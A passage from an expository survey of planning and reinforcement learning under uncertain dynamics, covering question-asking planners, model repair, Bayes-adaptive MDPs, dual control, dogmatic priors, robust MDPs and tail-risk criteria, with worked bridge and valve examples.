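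In longer tasks, the agent must also keep track of its uncertainty about what earlier actions did. Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Continuous Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, consider an agent that has taken 1,000 actions and relies on a fact that action 997 should have made true. Action 997 may have depended on the result of action 902, which any action in between could have undone. Their method tracks the risks attached to each fact from one action to the next and removes them when a sensor shows whether the fact is true.

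### Asking about the gaps

An agent can also ask an expert about a gap in its action descriptions instead of finding out by acting. In Weber (2012), *Planning, Acting, and Learning in Incomplete Domains*, an extended version of Goalie asks questions such as "Does collecting the parcel need light?" The agent still has to work out the plan itself, because it asks how actions work rather than which action to take.

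Goalie asks only about gaps that could make its current plan fail. One of its methods ranks them by adding up, for each gap f,

score(f) = Σ 1/k²,

where the sum runs over the smallest sets of gaps that include f and would make the plan fail, and k is the number of gaps in each set. In the plan that begins with the guard, the questions about whether the guard keeps the token and whether the gate must already be open score 1 each. The two questions about the light score ¼ each. Goalie does not ask whether the guard opens the gate, because the slot would open it anyway. If an answer shows that the plan will fail, the agent finds out early and can look for another.

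Weber compared this agent with one that asked no questions and another that asked about every gap before planning. The results for the printer problems show how much a few well-chosen questions can help.

| Chance that the designers gave an action gaps | Solved with no questions | Solved with ranked questions | Solved by asking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37 | 136 (average of 2.9 questions) | 151 (36.4 questions) |
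| 50% | 6 | 121 (6.0 questions) | 151 (75.3 questions) |
| 100% | 0 | 80 (17.6 questions) | 150 (145.2 questions) |

Asking the expert everything solved the most problems because it left the agent with an ordinary planning problem, but it put a much heavier burden on the expert.

### When the true model is not on the list

The methods described so far work only if the designer has marked every gap in the action descriptions. Suppose the agent puts its token in the slot and the gate stays closed. All 32 models predicted that the gate would open, so none of them is correct.

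In a system with noisy measurements, the agent also needs to decide how large a mismatch has to be before it matters. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe a system called HYDRA that simulates its plan and compares the predicted states with those it observes. It scores the mismatch as

C = (1/n) Σᵢ γⁱ · |observed stateᵢ − predicted stateᵢ|,

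where n is the number of states compared and γ is a discount factor, used here because small measurement errors build up over time. With γ at 0.9, gaps of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 at steps 1 to 3 give a score of about 0.018.

HYDRA treats a score above a set threshold as a sign that the model is wrong. For a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, the designers set the threshold at 0.009. A lower threshold would miss fewer real changes but cause more false alarms.

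Some changes to a system are hard to detect from the agent's success alone. Mohan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the score from each shot in a version of the video game Angry Birds, and treated large errors as a sign that the game had changed. They rated how well these errors separated changed games from normal ones on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The errors scored 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but only 0.53 when a storm pushed them off course.

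#### Why replanning is not enough

The usual response to a failed plan is to make a new one from the current state. This works if the failure was due to bad luck or a mistaken reading. But if the model is wrong, the new plan will contain the same mistake. For example, a robot with a model in which pushing a door always opens it will push a locked door, see that it is still closed and plan to push it again. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, note that such methods "fail repeatedly" when the environment has changed in an important way.

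*I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) describes a robot that keeps the parts of its plan that are still valid and generates new actions only where execution meets a gap. This makes replanning more efficient, but the robot still has to correct its model if the model is wrong.

#### Repairing the model

HYDRA searches for a small change to its model that would explain what it observed. It changes a number in the model by a fixed amount, simulates the same plan again and checks whether the predictions fit the observations better. It repeats this until the mismatch falls below a threshold, preferring repairs with fewer changes.

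In the main test with the cart and pole, Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times as heavy. HYDRA's model gave the cart a mass of 1 and allowed changes of 1 at a time, so the correct repair takes nine steps. The model had 14 adjustable numbers, and each could go up or down. There are about 94 million ways to combine nine such changes, even ignoring their order. HYDRA therefore assumes that the trouble has a single cause and changes only one number in each repair, which leaves 252 possible repairs of up to nine steps.

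The test had ten trials of 30 episodes each, and the cart became heavier after the seventh episode. Mohan and colleagues compared HYDRA with a planner that could not repair its model and with two reinforcement learning agents, one of which kept learning after the change. They report that repairing the model keeps a planning agent effective and takes comparatively few interactions with the environment. A person can also understand the repair, because it explicitly represents the cart as heavier.

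Chao and colleagues applied HYDRA to simulated military missions in which aircraft had to destroy a target while avoiding missiles. The simulators' standard planners failed completely when the environment changed, and HYDRA performed better. But the designers had to choose which parts of the model HYDRA could alter, such as the range of enemy missiles and the location of severe weather. They therefore still had to list what might be wrong with the model, though they didn't have to predict which items on the list would be.

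### Several repairs for one failure

A repair can fit the observations and still be wrong. If a cart barely moves when pushed, the cart may be heavier than expected, or the push may be weaker than expected. Either explanation might fit what the agent has seen so far, but the two could lead to different predictions later.

Examples of plans that should work and plans that should not can help narrow the choice of repairs to an action description. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses language models to look for repairs, given both kinds of example. Several repairs may still fit all the examples.

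In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, Hwang and Won (2026) studied an agent that keeps alternative hypotheses about how a system works. They simulated 24 devices with two stages each. Each stage accepted or rejected a setting of four switches according to a hidden rule. For each stage, the language model GPT-6 Astra proposed a rule that fitted six observations. One agent treated the proposed rules as certain. Another put half its probability on the proposed rule and spread the other half evenly over every rule that fitted the observations. Both agents could pay 8 for a backup that always completed the task.

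The agent that kept the alternatives had costs 2.14% lower, even without running any tests. It could also use its uncertainty to decide whether a test was worth the price. In one task, a test had a 27.8% chance of a favourable result, which would reduce the expected cost from 8 to 3.41. The expected saving was

0.278 × (8 − 3.41) ≈ 1.28.

The test cost 1, so it was worth running. The result was favourable, and the agent completed the task at a total cost of 4.25 instead of 8.

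Tests were less useful when resetting and preparing the device also added to the agent's costs. When the agent did a long series of tasks, it learned much of what it needed to know from ordinary work. In that setting, an agent that gave every compatible rule equal weight and ran no tests had lower costs than one that favoured the language model's proposal and chose its tests carefully. Hwang and Won therefore give good reason to keep several repairs, but less reason to favour the one a language model suggests.

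### Finding out after the damage

The main objection to learning during execution is that the agent may notice a failure only after it has caused damage. Goalie's method assumes that an action changes nothing if its preconditions do not hold. This is reasonable when a key does not fit a lock, but not when a drug harms a patient with an unlisted allergy.

Even an action that works as described can do permanent harm. If the slot puts out the light, the agent sees this at once, but it has already spent its token. If collecting the parcel needs light, none of the three actions can help. Goalie may also reach such a dead end because it carries out its next action as long as that action might work, even if it can already determine that a later one will fail.

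Weber and Bryce point out that an agent cannot always tell whether an earlier action worked, so it may take many more steps on a false assumption. HYDRA compares its predictions with what happened only after it has carried out a plan. In the cart and pole test, the agent got a fresh start with each episode. In a real mission, an aircraft lost while discovering a missile's longer range would still be gone at the next attempt. Hwang and Won's experiment did not include this kind of loss either, because the agents could always pay for the backup.

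Weber's question-asking agent partly solves this problem, because it keeps asking until it has a plan that works under every remaining model. At the gate, it could ask whether collecting the parcel needs light before spending the token. But it can ask only about gaps that someone has marked. The engineers behind the wingtip probe on X-15-3 did not know that its motor needed thick air, so they would not have marked that as a possible precondition.

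## Weighing the possible models by probability

A planner that counts the models in which a plan fails gives a far-fetched model the same weight as a likely one. An agent that assigns a probability to each model can instead look for the plan with the highest expected reward. It can also work out whether a test is worth running, which is the case if the expected gain from the result is greater than the reward lost by running the test.

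### Making the belief part of the state

An agent that does not know the dynamics cannot observe which model is true, but it does know its own belief b about the models. Adding b to the physical state s gives a combined state (s, b) that the agent can fully observe and that changes according to known rules. This larger problem is called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, Arumugam and Singh (2022) trace the idea to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959, in which each action changes both the world and the agent's model of it.

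One equation defines the best policy:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_b(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, b′) ].

V(s, b) is the highest average reward the agent can expect from now on, given where it is and what it believes. To find it, the agent compares its actions. Each action a brings an immediate reward R(s, a) and then leads to some next state s′. The chance of each next state, averaged over the models, is

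P_b(s′ | s, a) = Σ_m b(m) T_m(s′ | s, a).

The agent multiplies that chance by V(s′, b′), the value of being in s′ with the belief b′ that it will hold by then. It adds up these products and discounts the total by γ because the rewards come later. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(m) = b(m) · T_m(s′ | s, a) / P_b(s′ | s, a).

A model that made the observed result likely gains probability, and a model that ruled it out drops to zero.

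Learning enters the equation only through b′, and the agent gets no extra reward for gathering information. A test has value because an agent that knows more can choose better actions later, which raises V(s′, b′).

For a single step, P_b is the same average that made the locked yard look escapable, but the agent now works out a new average after every possible result. After a failed push, the probability that the gate will open drops to zero, so the agent can see before it enters the yard that pushing again after a failure would be useless.

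An agent without a short list of models can store its belief as counts. Suppose an action can lead to either of two states, and the agent starts as if it had seen each state once. After it actually sees one state three times and the other once, it gives the more common one a probability of 4/6.

### Dual control

Control engineers also encountered this problem. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that the controller of an unfamiliar system must both steer it well using current information and experiment in order to steer it better later. These aims partly conflict, and he called the problem dual control. A driver who brakes hard on an empty road to see how a new car responds has both aims. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can find the best balance in principle, though the calculation is often impractical.

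In reinforcement learning, this is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. In *Probabilistic Exploration in Planning while Learning*, Karakoulas (1995) gives "identification" and "probing" as other names for exploration, and "control" for exploitation.

A small example shows the difference between three ways a controller can behave. A tank is 10 degrees too cold, and each turn of a valve warms it by either 0.5 or 1.5 degrees, with equal probability. The operator wants to minimize the average squared error.

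Under certainty equivalence, the operator acts as if the best estimate were exactly right. The estimate is 1 degree per turn, so the operator makes ten turns. The tank ends up 5 degrees too cold or too hot, so the average squared error is 25.

Caution means acting less forcefully because the estimate may be wrong. If the warming per turn has mean g and variance v, and the tank is x degrees too cold, the best single adjustment is

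number of turns = x · g / (g² + v).

Here g is 1 and v is 0.25, which gives eight turns. The tank ends up 6 degrees too cold or 2 degrees too hot, and the average squared error falls to 20.

Probing means acting partly to learn. Suppose draughts also shift the tank's temperature at random, typically by about 2 degrees. After one turn of the valve, the two models' predictions differ by only 1 degree, which the draughts can easily hide, but after eight turns they differ by 8 degrees. If the tank is already at the right temperature, neither a cautious operator nor one who relies on certainty equivalence will touch the valve, so neither learns anything. A probing operator might turn the valve a few times anyway, accepting a small error now to be ready for the next cold spell.

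Caution can therefore get in the way of learning. An operator who is very unsure how the valve behaves barely moves it, so they learn little about it.

### What a test is worth at the bridges

An agent at the river that relied on certainty equivalence would assume that the likelier bridge was sound and walk across. The Bayes-adaptive agent compares this with testing first. Crossing by the left bridge without a test is worth 10p on average, staying home is worth 6, and testing and then crossing by the sound bridge is worth 9. Before subtracting the cost of the test, the value of knowing which bridge is sound is

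10 − max(10p, 10(1 − p), 6).

| Probability that the left bridge is sound | Cross by the left bridge untested | Stay home | Test first | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 6 | 9 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.8 the agent should be willing to give up as much as 2 for the information. The test costs 1, so testing is the better plan. Above p = 0.9 the information is worth less than the test costs, so the agent crosses without testing. At p = 0.95 it accepts a 5% chance of the pit to save a cost of 1, which an agent strongly averse to bad outcomes would not do.

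#### An unreliable test

Suppose instead that each test is right nine times in ten, independently of the others. At p = 0.8, the test points to the left bridge with probability 0.74, and the agent's belief in that bridge rises to about 0.97. With probability 0.26 it points to the right bridge, and the belief in the left bridge drops to about 0.31. In both cases the agent does best to follow the test. The plan is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, the same as crossing without a test, so a single test gains nothing.

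If the agent can repeat the test, the plan improves. An agent that tests again whenever the result leaves it less than 90% sure gets about 8.3 on average. To see that the first test is worth running, the agent has to consider that it may run a second. This is why the value of each result in the equation depends on everything the agent could do afterwards.

#### A dangerous test

Now let the test be accurate again, but suppose that it destroys the agent with probability q. Testing first is then worth

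10(1 − q) − 1 = 9 − 10q.

At p = 0.8, testing first is better than crossing untested only if q is below 0.1. At p = 0.5, where the alternative is to stay home with 6, the test is worth running if q is below 0.3. The agent accepts a more dangerous test when the information is worth more.

A planner that requires success under every possible model finds no plan here, because no plan is certain to get the agent across if q is above zero. Averaging gives an answer, but it treats destruction as an ordinary loss of 10 that a large enough gain can offset.

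### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The two bridges are easy because the belief is a single number and the task is short. In general the agent has to compute a value for every combination of physical state and belief. Arumugam and Singh find that the standard method takes time proportional to

(states × beliefs) × actions × states × models × steps.

With ten possible models, a belief consists of ten probabilities that add up to 1. If the planner rounds each probability to the nearest tenth, there are 92,378 different beliefs. If it rounds to the nearest hundredth, there are about 4 trillion.

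Slot machines are an exception if playing one reveals nothing about the others. The player can then calculate a number for each machine, called its Gittins index, from that machine's record alone, and always play the machine with the highest index. Most problems cannot be split up this way, because an action also changes where the agent is.

Arumugam and Singh point out that an agent needs to plan over beliefs only while it still has something to learn. Once only one model remains possible, the rest of the task is an ordinary MDP. They define the information horizon as the number of steps needed to reach that point in the worst case. If any first action reveals the true model, a task of a thousand steps has an information horizon of one. They also propose treating similar beliefs as the same, which shortens the calculation but loses some accuracy.

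### What the shortcuts lose

The simplest shortcut is to plan with the averaged (mean) model and update the belief after each action. The agent learns as it acts, but its planning doesn't take future learning into account. In the bridge example with p = 0.8, it values testing at 8 − 1 = 7 because it assumes the test will teach it nothing. It never tests, whatever the value of p.

An agent can also draw one model at random from its belief and act as if that model were true. Whichever model it draws, it then assumes that it already knows which bridge is sound, so again the test looks like a waste. At p = 0.8 it crosses by the left bridge 80% of the time and by the right bridge 20% of the time, which is worth

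10 × (0.8² + 0.2²) = 6.8.

That is less than it would get by always crossing on the left. When the agent can recover from its mistakes, drawing models at random is much more useful, because over many attempts the agent tries everything that still looks promising.

Many researchers keep the mean model but add a bonus for actions whose results are uncertain. In the algorithm of Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, the agent plans with the adjusted reward

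(1 − u) × estimated reward + u × uncertainty,

where u runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the agent's uncertainty about the action. When the agent knows very little, it largely ignores its reward estimate, which is probably unreliable anyway.

Ma and Lee compared several methods on two standard problems, with 500 runs of 1,000 steps each. In Chain, the agent has to move through five states, despite random slips, to reach a large reward at the far end. In Loop, two five-step circuits start from the same place, and one gives a reward of 2 per lap while the other gives 1.

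| Method | Average total reward, Chain | Average total reward, Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean model, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| One model drawn at random | 3,158 | 377 |
| Mean model with a simple bonus | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

An agent that always took the poorer loop would collect 200, and one that always took the better loop would collect 400. The agent that used the mean model with no bonus collected little more than 200. But more elaborate methods are not always better. BEETLE, which tries to approximate the full Bayesian solution, scored only 1,754 on Chain.

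Neither problem has a trap, so these scores measure how fast the agents learned, not how safely. This kind of bonus is larger for more uncertain steps, so at the river it could lead the agent to step onto an untested bridge and die.

#### Searching through sampled futures

Tree search approximates the full equation more closely. The agent draws a model from its belief, simulates a run in which that model is true, and records how well its actions turned out. It repeats this many times, drawing a new model each time. Runs with different true models share the same actions until their results differ, so the simulated outcomes can include the benefit of testing which model is true.

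*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) adapts this method to tasks with several stages. In one task, an agent on a slippery 10-by-10 grid had to visit three places in order. The usual version of the search, which does not record which stages the agent has completed, succeeded 7.84% of the time. Adding this record to the state raised the success rate to 99.81% after the same number of training episodes. An agent that tracks its uncertainty carefully can still fail if its state leaves out other information it needs.

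Hau and Abate also tried a simple precaution in which the agent took its second-choice action if its first choice was too likely, according to its model, to lead straight into an unsafe square. Over 40 training episodes, the average number of violations fell from 21.5 to 18.7, or about 13%. This difference is roughly the size of the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that the precaution helps. The check also covers only the next step, so it would miss a safe square that has no safe way out.

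#### Paying for information directly

Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, give the agent a second objective alongside its task. It chooses actions to minimise

task cost − λ × expected information about the dynamics,

where λ sets how much the information counts. For a single unknown number with a bell-shaped belief, the information from one step is

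½ ln(1 + F²Σ / P).

F is how strongly the next state depends on the unknown number, Σ is the variance of the agent's belief about that number, and P is the variance of the random noise. In the tank example, F is the number of turns, Σ is 0.25 and P is 4. One turn of the valve scores about 0.03 and eight turns score about 0.80, so a positive λ gives the operator a reason to turn the valve further.

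The experiments covered a simple vehicle, a damped pendulum and two chases in which the agent had to work out what its pursuer was trying to do. In all four, a larger λ gave the agent more accurate estimates of the dynamics and better predictions of movements it had not seen. In one chase, an agent that only tried to escape still learned more than one that moved at random. Palafox and colleagues suspect that the best places to flee to were also informative.

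These experiments measured learning and prediction, so they don't show how much the extra probing hurt the agents' performance on their tasks. The true system also always had the form the agent assumed, with only its parameter values unknown.

Unlike the Bellman equation, the method rewards information even if nothing the agent could learn would change its plans, so the designer has to find a sensible λ. It also gives the agent the same credit whether it learns which bridge is sound by testing or by falling through, so only the task cost can steer the agent away from the fall.

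### Contingent Latent Planning

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, the source of the earlier proof about planners that use only an average outcome, also presents a planner designed to avoid that problem, called Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP, November 2026). CoLaP starts with a neural network that has learned from recorded episodes to predict the next camera image in a compressed form. The network predicts only one outcome for each plan, roughly the average of what might happen.

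CoLaP makes three additions. First, it generates eight possible futures for each plan. Second, it scores each future by estimating how long the agent would still need to reach the goal. The estimated time from one state to another can differ from the time back, since an agent can fall through ice in a moment but may be unable to get out. Third, it gives each plan an alternative ending, and the agent can choose between the endings after seeing the results of the first step or two.

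Two examples show what these additions are for. In one, the direct route to a goal takes 10 time units but crosses ice. The agent falls through with probability 0.5 and is then stuck until the episode ends at 50. The direct route takes an average of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 units,

so a detour of 20 is better. This example concerns chance. Whether the ice gives way is a matter of luck on each crossing, and the agent cannot find out beforehand.

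In the other example, two doors lead to the goal in 10 units each, but one of them is locked. Choosing the wrong door costs another 8 units, so guessing takes an average of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 units.

A switch that shows which door is locked is 2 units out of the way. Checking it first takes 12 units in total, which is better than guessing. If the agent were more than 75% sure which door was open, guessing would be faster. This example concerns an unknown fact, because the lock is already set when the agent starts and does not change.

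The paper proves that a choice of endings improves a plan only if the agent sees something that changes its best course before the irreversible outcome occurs. The switch example meets this condition, but the ice example does not because the agent gets no warning before it falls.

The researchers tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks with 200 episodes each. They compared it with the network's original planner and with three policies trained on the same recordings to act without planning.

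| Task | What can happen | Original planner | Best policy without planning | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room | Agent falls through ice | 75.0% | 67.0% | 99.5% |
| Choose between two doorways | Floor gives way at one | 39.0% | 73.5% | 83.5% |
| Change rooms | Random pushes, nothing permanent | 93.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Find the open door | One door is locked | 0.0% | 7.0% | 71.0% |
| Move an arm past a narrow hazard | Arm breaks | 60.5% | 78.0% | 92.0% |
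| Move an arm past a wide hazard | Arm breaks | 57.0% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Push a block past a pit | Block falls in | 37.5% | 42.0% | 13.5% |
| Push a block past a pit | Pusher falls in | 46.0% | 65.5% | 50.5% |
| Carry a cube past a hole | Cube falls in | 0.0% | 32.5% | 0.5% |

CoLaP averaged 66.8%, compared with 45.4% for the original planner. On the last three tasks, which involve handling objects, a policy without planning did better. In the cube task, the robot arm fills most of the image, and the network's compressed version of the image barely changes when the cube moves. In the task where the block can fall, the planner looks only five steps ahead, which is too few to show the benefit of going around the pit.

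On four of the tasks, the researchers let a planner that predicted only one future consider at least twenty times as many plans, so that it took as long as CoLaP. CoLaP still succeeded 12 to 26 percentage points more often.

The locked door is the best test of planning to learn. CoLaP succeeded in 71% of episodes, compared with 59% for an agent that had the same eight futures but only one ending per plan. When the researchers replaced the learned predictions with the true simulator, the choice of endings raised success from 59% to 87%. The agent visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes when it had a choice of endings, and never when it had one ending per plan.

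CoLaP learned which outcomes were permanent without anyone labelling them, but the recordings it learned from included many accidents. In the training data for the wide hazard, the arm broke in 21.6% of episodes. An agent that must avoid even its first accident has to get that knowledge from another source.

### When the starting belief is wrong

All these methods begin with a prior, the agent's belief before it has observed anything. In most learning problems, evidence gradually corrects a poor prior. But if a poor prior leads the agent not to look, the agent never gets the evidence that would correct it.

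Suppose p is 0.5 and the test at the bridges is harmless, but the agent believes it has a 40% chance of being fatal. The agent values testing at 9 − 4 = 5 and staying home at 6, so it stays home. It learns nothing about the test there, and thinking longer won't correct its belief, so it settles for 6 when testing is actually worth 9.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Leike and Hutter, proves that a prior can make an agent stick to almost any behaviour. The proof concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could generate. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior for any policy that a program could follow. This prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.

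Let all values lie between 0 and 1, and let ε be a small number such as 0.05. The dogmatic prior gives the punishing environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), or about 95%. Departing from the policy can then be worth at most

ε/(1 + ε) ≈ 0.048.

The agent will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so. Its belief in the punishing environment also stays at 95%, because that environment and the ordinary ones produce exactly the same observations until the agent disobeys.

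The chosen policy can be very bad. An agent predicting a string of zeros and ones might get only every third digit right, while someone tossing a coin would get half of them right. Under at least one prior, doing nothing is almost the best possible policy.

The agent does badly because it believes it might fall into a trap, whether or not the trap exists, and two exceptions help to explain this. An agent that cares only about its next reward can still learn to predict well, because possible harm further in the future doesn't affect its choices. An agent in an MDP where every state remains reachable will also eventually act optimally if it plans further and further ahead over time.

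*AIXIjs* (2017) explains that a Bayesian agent may stop exploring before it has found the best policy, even with a reasonable prior. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), results like the dogmatic prior refuted the conjecture that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment.

A bonus for uncertainty does not solve the problem either. Ma and Lee construct an example in which an agent choosing between two slot machines starts out confident and wrong. Its bonus is therefore small, and with high probability it keeps choosing the worse machine indefinitely, even though trying the other would be perfectly safe.

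### The Bayesian reply

A defender of averaging can answer that the agent is right to stay home, given what it believes. If the test really had a 40% chance of killing it, nobody would want it to test. The problem is the belief, and a rule that forces the agent to explore anyway would also force it to explore when the danger was real. Leike and Hutter describe an agent, BayesExp, that adds this kind of exploration and eventually does well on average over time, whatever its prior. They note that it has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

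The defender can also object that the dogmatic prior is contrived, since few designers would give 95% of the probability to a world that punishes one specific departure from one specific policy. Leike and Hutter agree that such priors are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. A prior over all programs depends on the programming language. One proposal is to allow only languages that are easy to translate into a standard language, but that leaves open which language should be the standard.

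This difficulty matters most for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but an engineer with a list of ten possible faults can often base the prior on repair records. The probabilities also may not need to be very accurate. At the bridges, for example, if a harmless test costs 1, every value of p between 0.1 and 0.9 leads to the same plan.

Outside that range, overestimating the probability can lose the agent much more than underestimating it. If the correct probability is 0.95 and the agent believes 0.8, it runs an unnecessary test and gets 9 instead of 9.5. If the correct probability is 0.5 and the agent believes 0.95, it crosses without testing and gets an average of 5 instead of 9, with an even chance of ending up in the pit. A designer can look for such cases in advance by varying the prior and checking whether the plan changes. If a modest change turns "test first" into "cross now",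 the designer has good reason to include the test.

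## Guarding against the worst case and the bad tail

In the bridge example, an agent that maximizes its average reward crosses without testing if it is 95% sure the left bridge is safe, and one time in twenty it ends up in the pit. A designer who finds this risk too high can judge plans by their result under the least favourable model, or by the average of their worst outcomes. Either choice can change what the agent does, but it can also make planning much harder. The usual way to keep planning manageable gives up some of the benefit of learning.

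### A game against nature

In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, set out the theory of robust Markov decision processes. The designer supplies a set of possible dynamics, the uncertainty set, without saying how probable each is. The agent chooses a policy, and then an imaginary opponent, nature, picks the dynamics in the set that are worst for that policy. The agent therefore looks for

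max over π of min over T of V_T(π),

where V_T(π) is the average reward of policy π under dynamics T. Planning for certain success over a finite list also ignores probabilities, but a robust MDP compares rewards, and its set can be infinite. It might contain every probability between 0.6 and 0.9, for example.

The standard method solves a max-min version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over T of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

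Suppose an action restarts a pump with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and a restart is worth 10 while a failure is worth 0. The worst case is 0.6, so the action is valued at 6 before discounting. A computer can start from any guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so when γ is 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its starting size within 44 rounds.

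The equation uses the worst dynamics for each state and action separately. This is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the dynamics in one place never restrict which dynamics are possible in another. The name fits because two unknown numbers with independent ranges fill a rectangle on a graph. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) distinguishes two versions. Under sa-rectangularity, the worst dynamics can be chosen independently for every pair of state and action. Under the more general s-rectangularity, they can be chosen independently for every state, but the effects of different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

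### What rectangularity does to a test

Exactly one of the two bridges is sound. An sa-rectangular set cannot express this, so it has to include a model in which both are rotten. An s-rectangular set can, because the agent chooses between the bridges in a single state. But it cannot link the test result to which bridge is sound. Running the test puts the agent in a new state, such as "at home, test favoured the left bridge", and the set allows either bridge to be the sound one from there, whatever the test showed.

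| Plan | Worst case with fixed dynamics | Worst case if nature can choose again after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 6 | 6 |
| Toss a coin and cross | 5 | 5 |
| Test, then stay home | 5 | 5 |
| Test, then cross by the favoured bridge | 9 | −1 |

With fixed dynamics, the agent tests, crosses and gets 9 under both models. If it plans as though the dynamics could change after the test, it can't use the result to judge the bridge it is about to cross, so it stays home and gets 6. It loses 3 by guarding against a change that cannot happen.

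Iyengar acknowledges this mismatch in a passage reproduced in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024). He says that the true dynamics are fixed, so the version with fixed dynamics is the appropriate one. But he works with the version in which nature can choose again, because finding the best policy for fixed dynamics is NP-hard. The result is still a valid guarantee, since a plan does at least as well against fixed dynamics as against an opponent that can change them, and an agent that stays home will get at least 6.

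The same loss can occur where no mistake is permanent. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1, the other to a bad state with no reward, and the agent returns to the start from either. There are two possible models, which differ in which action is the good one. If the agent must follow the same rule whenever it is at the start, it can do no better than toss a coin each time. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this guarantees an expected discounted reward of 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin once and then uses what it has seen can guarantee 4.29, close to the 4.74 it would get if it knew the good action from the beginning. But if the good action can also be redrawn at random before each choice, past experience doesn't help and the guarantee drops back to 2.37.

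Without any form of rectangularity, even evaluating a single policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément shows this with a problem in which the agent has no choices. The agent earns 1 whenever it is in its home state, so the worst transition probabilities are those that keep it away for as long as possible. The states are linked by the rule that the probabilities of entering each state must add up to 1, as must the probabilities of leaving it. Under this rule, the worst outcome is a tour that takes the agent through every other state exactly once before it returns home. Calculating the worst case therefore requires finding out whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

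Some methods fall in between. An r-rectangular uncertainty set builds all the transition probabilities from a few underlying factors that can vary independently, so a single factor, such as the weather, can affect many states at once. Zouitine and colleagues instead build up a list of bad models one at a time. Their program finds the best policy for one model, searches the uncertainty set for the model under which the current policy does worst, adds that model to the list and revises the policy. On simulated walking robots, this took about twice as long as ordinary training. They consider only policies that depend on the current state, so an agent cannot use what it learned earlier in the same run.

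### Percentiles and tail averages

A designer who has probabilities for the models can be cautious without planning for the very worst case. One option is to judge a plan by a percentile of its results, also known as value at risk (VaR). The 20th percentile, for example, is the lowest value for which the plan's result is at or below that value at least 20% of the time. Another option is to use the tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean of a chosen fraction of the worst results, such as the worst 20%.

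Suppose the agent at the river has no test and is 80% sure the left bridge is safe. Crossing has a mean of 8, but the worst 20% of outcomes all end in the pit, so its 20% tail average is 0. Staying home always gives 6, so an agent that maximizes its 20% tail average stays home.

| Fraction of outcomes averaged | Cross by the left bridge | Stay home |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 6 |
| Worst 80% | 7.5 | 6 |
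| Worst 50% | 6 | 6 |
| Worst 40% | 5 | 6 |
| Worst 20% | 0 | 6 |

For a fraction α of at least 1 − p, the value of crossing is

10 − 10(1 − p)/α.

Percentiles change much more abruptly. The 20th percentile of crossing is 0, but the 25th is 10, because the pit accounts for only 20% of outcomes. An agent that used the 25th percentile would cross, and would still cross if the pit were worth −1,000 instead of 0, even though the 25% tail average would drop from 2 to −798.

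Tail-averse agents use the accurate test if it is available. Testing and then crossing gives 9 every time, so the average over any fraction of its worst outcomes is also 9. At p = 0.95, an agent that maximizes its average outcome crosses without testing. An agent that averages only its worst 20% of outcomes values the untested crossing at 7.5, so it runs the test.

A designer also has to decide which uncertainty the tail should cover. Suppose the agent knows that both bridges fail on one crossing in ten. Only one model is possible, with a mean reward of 9, so an agent that is cautious only about which model is true sees no risk in crossing. An agent that looks at the tail of its total reward sees a reward of 0 in the worst 10% of outcomes. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, being cautious only about the model suits tasks that an agent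 carries out many times, because good and bad luck even out.

### Tail averages for an agent that learns

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply the tail average to the total reward of an agent that is still learning the dynamics, which covers both bad luck and unfavourable models. Their method uses an equivalent definition of the tail average: the agent's mean reward when an adversary changes the probabilities of complete courses of events to make that mean as low as possible. The adversary may multiply each probability by up to 1/α, as long as all the probabilities still add up to 1.

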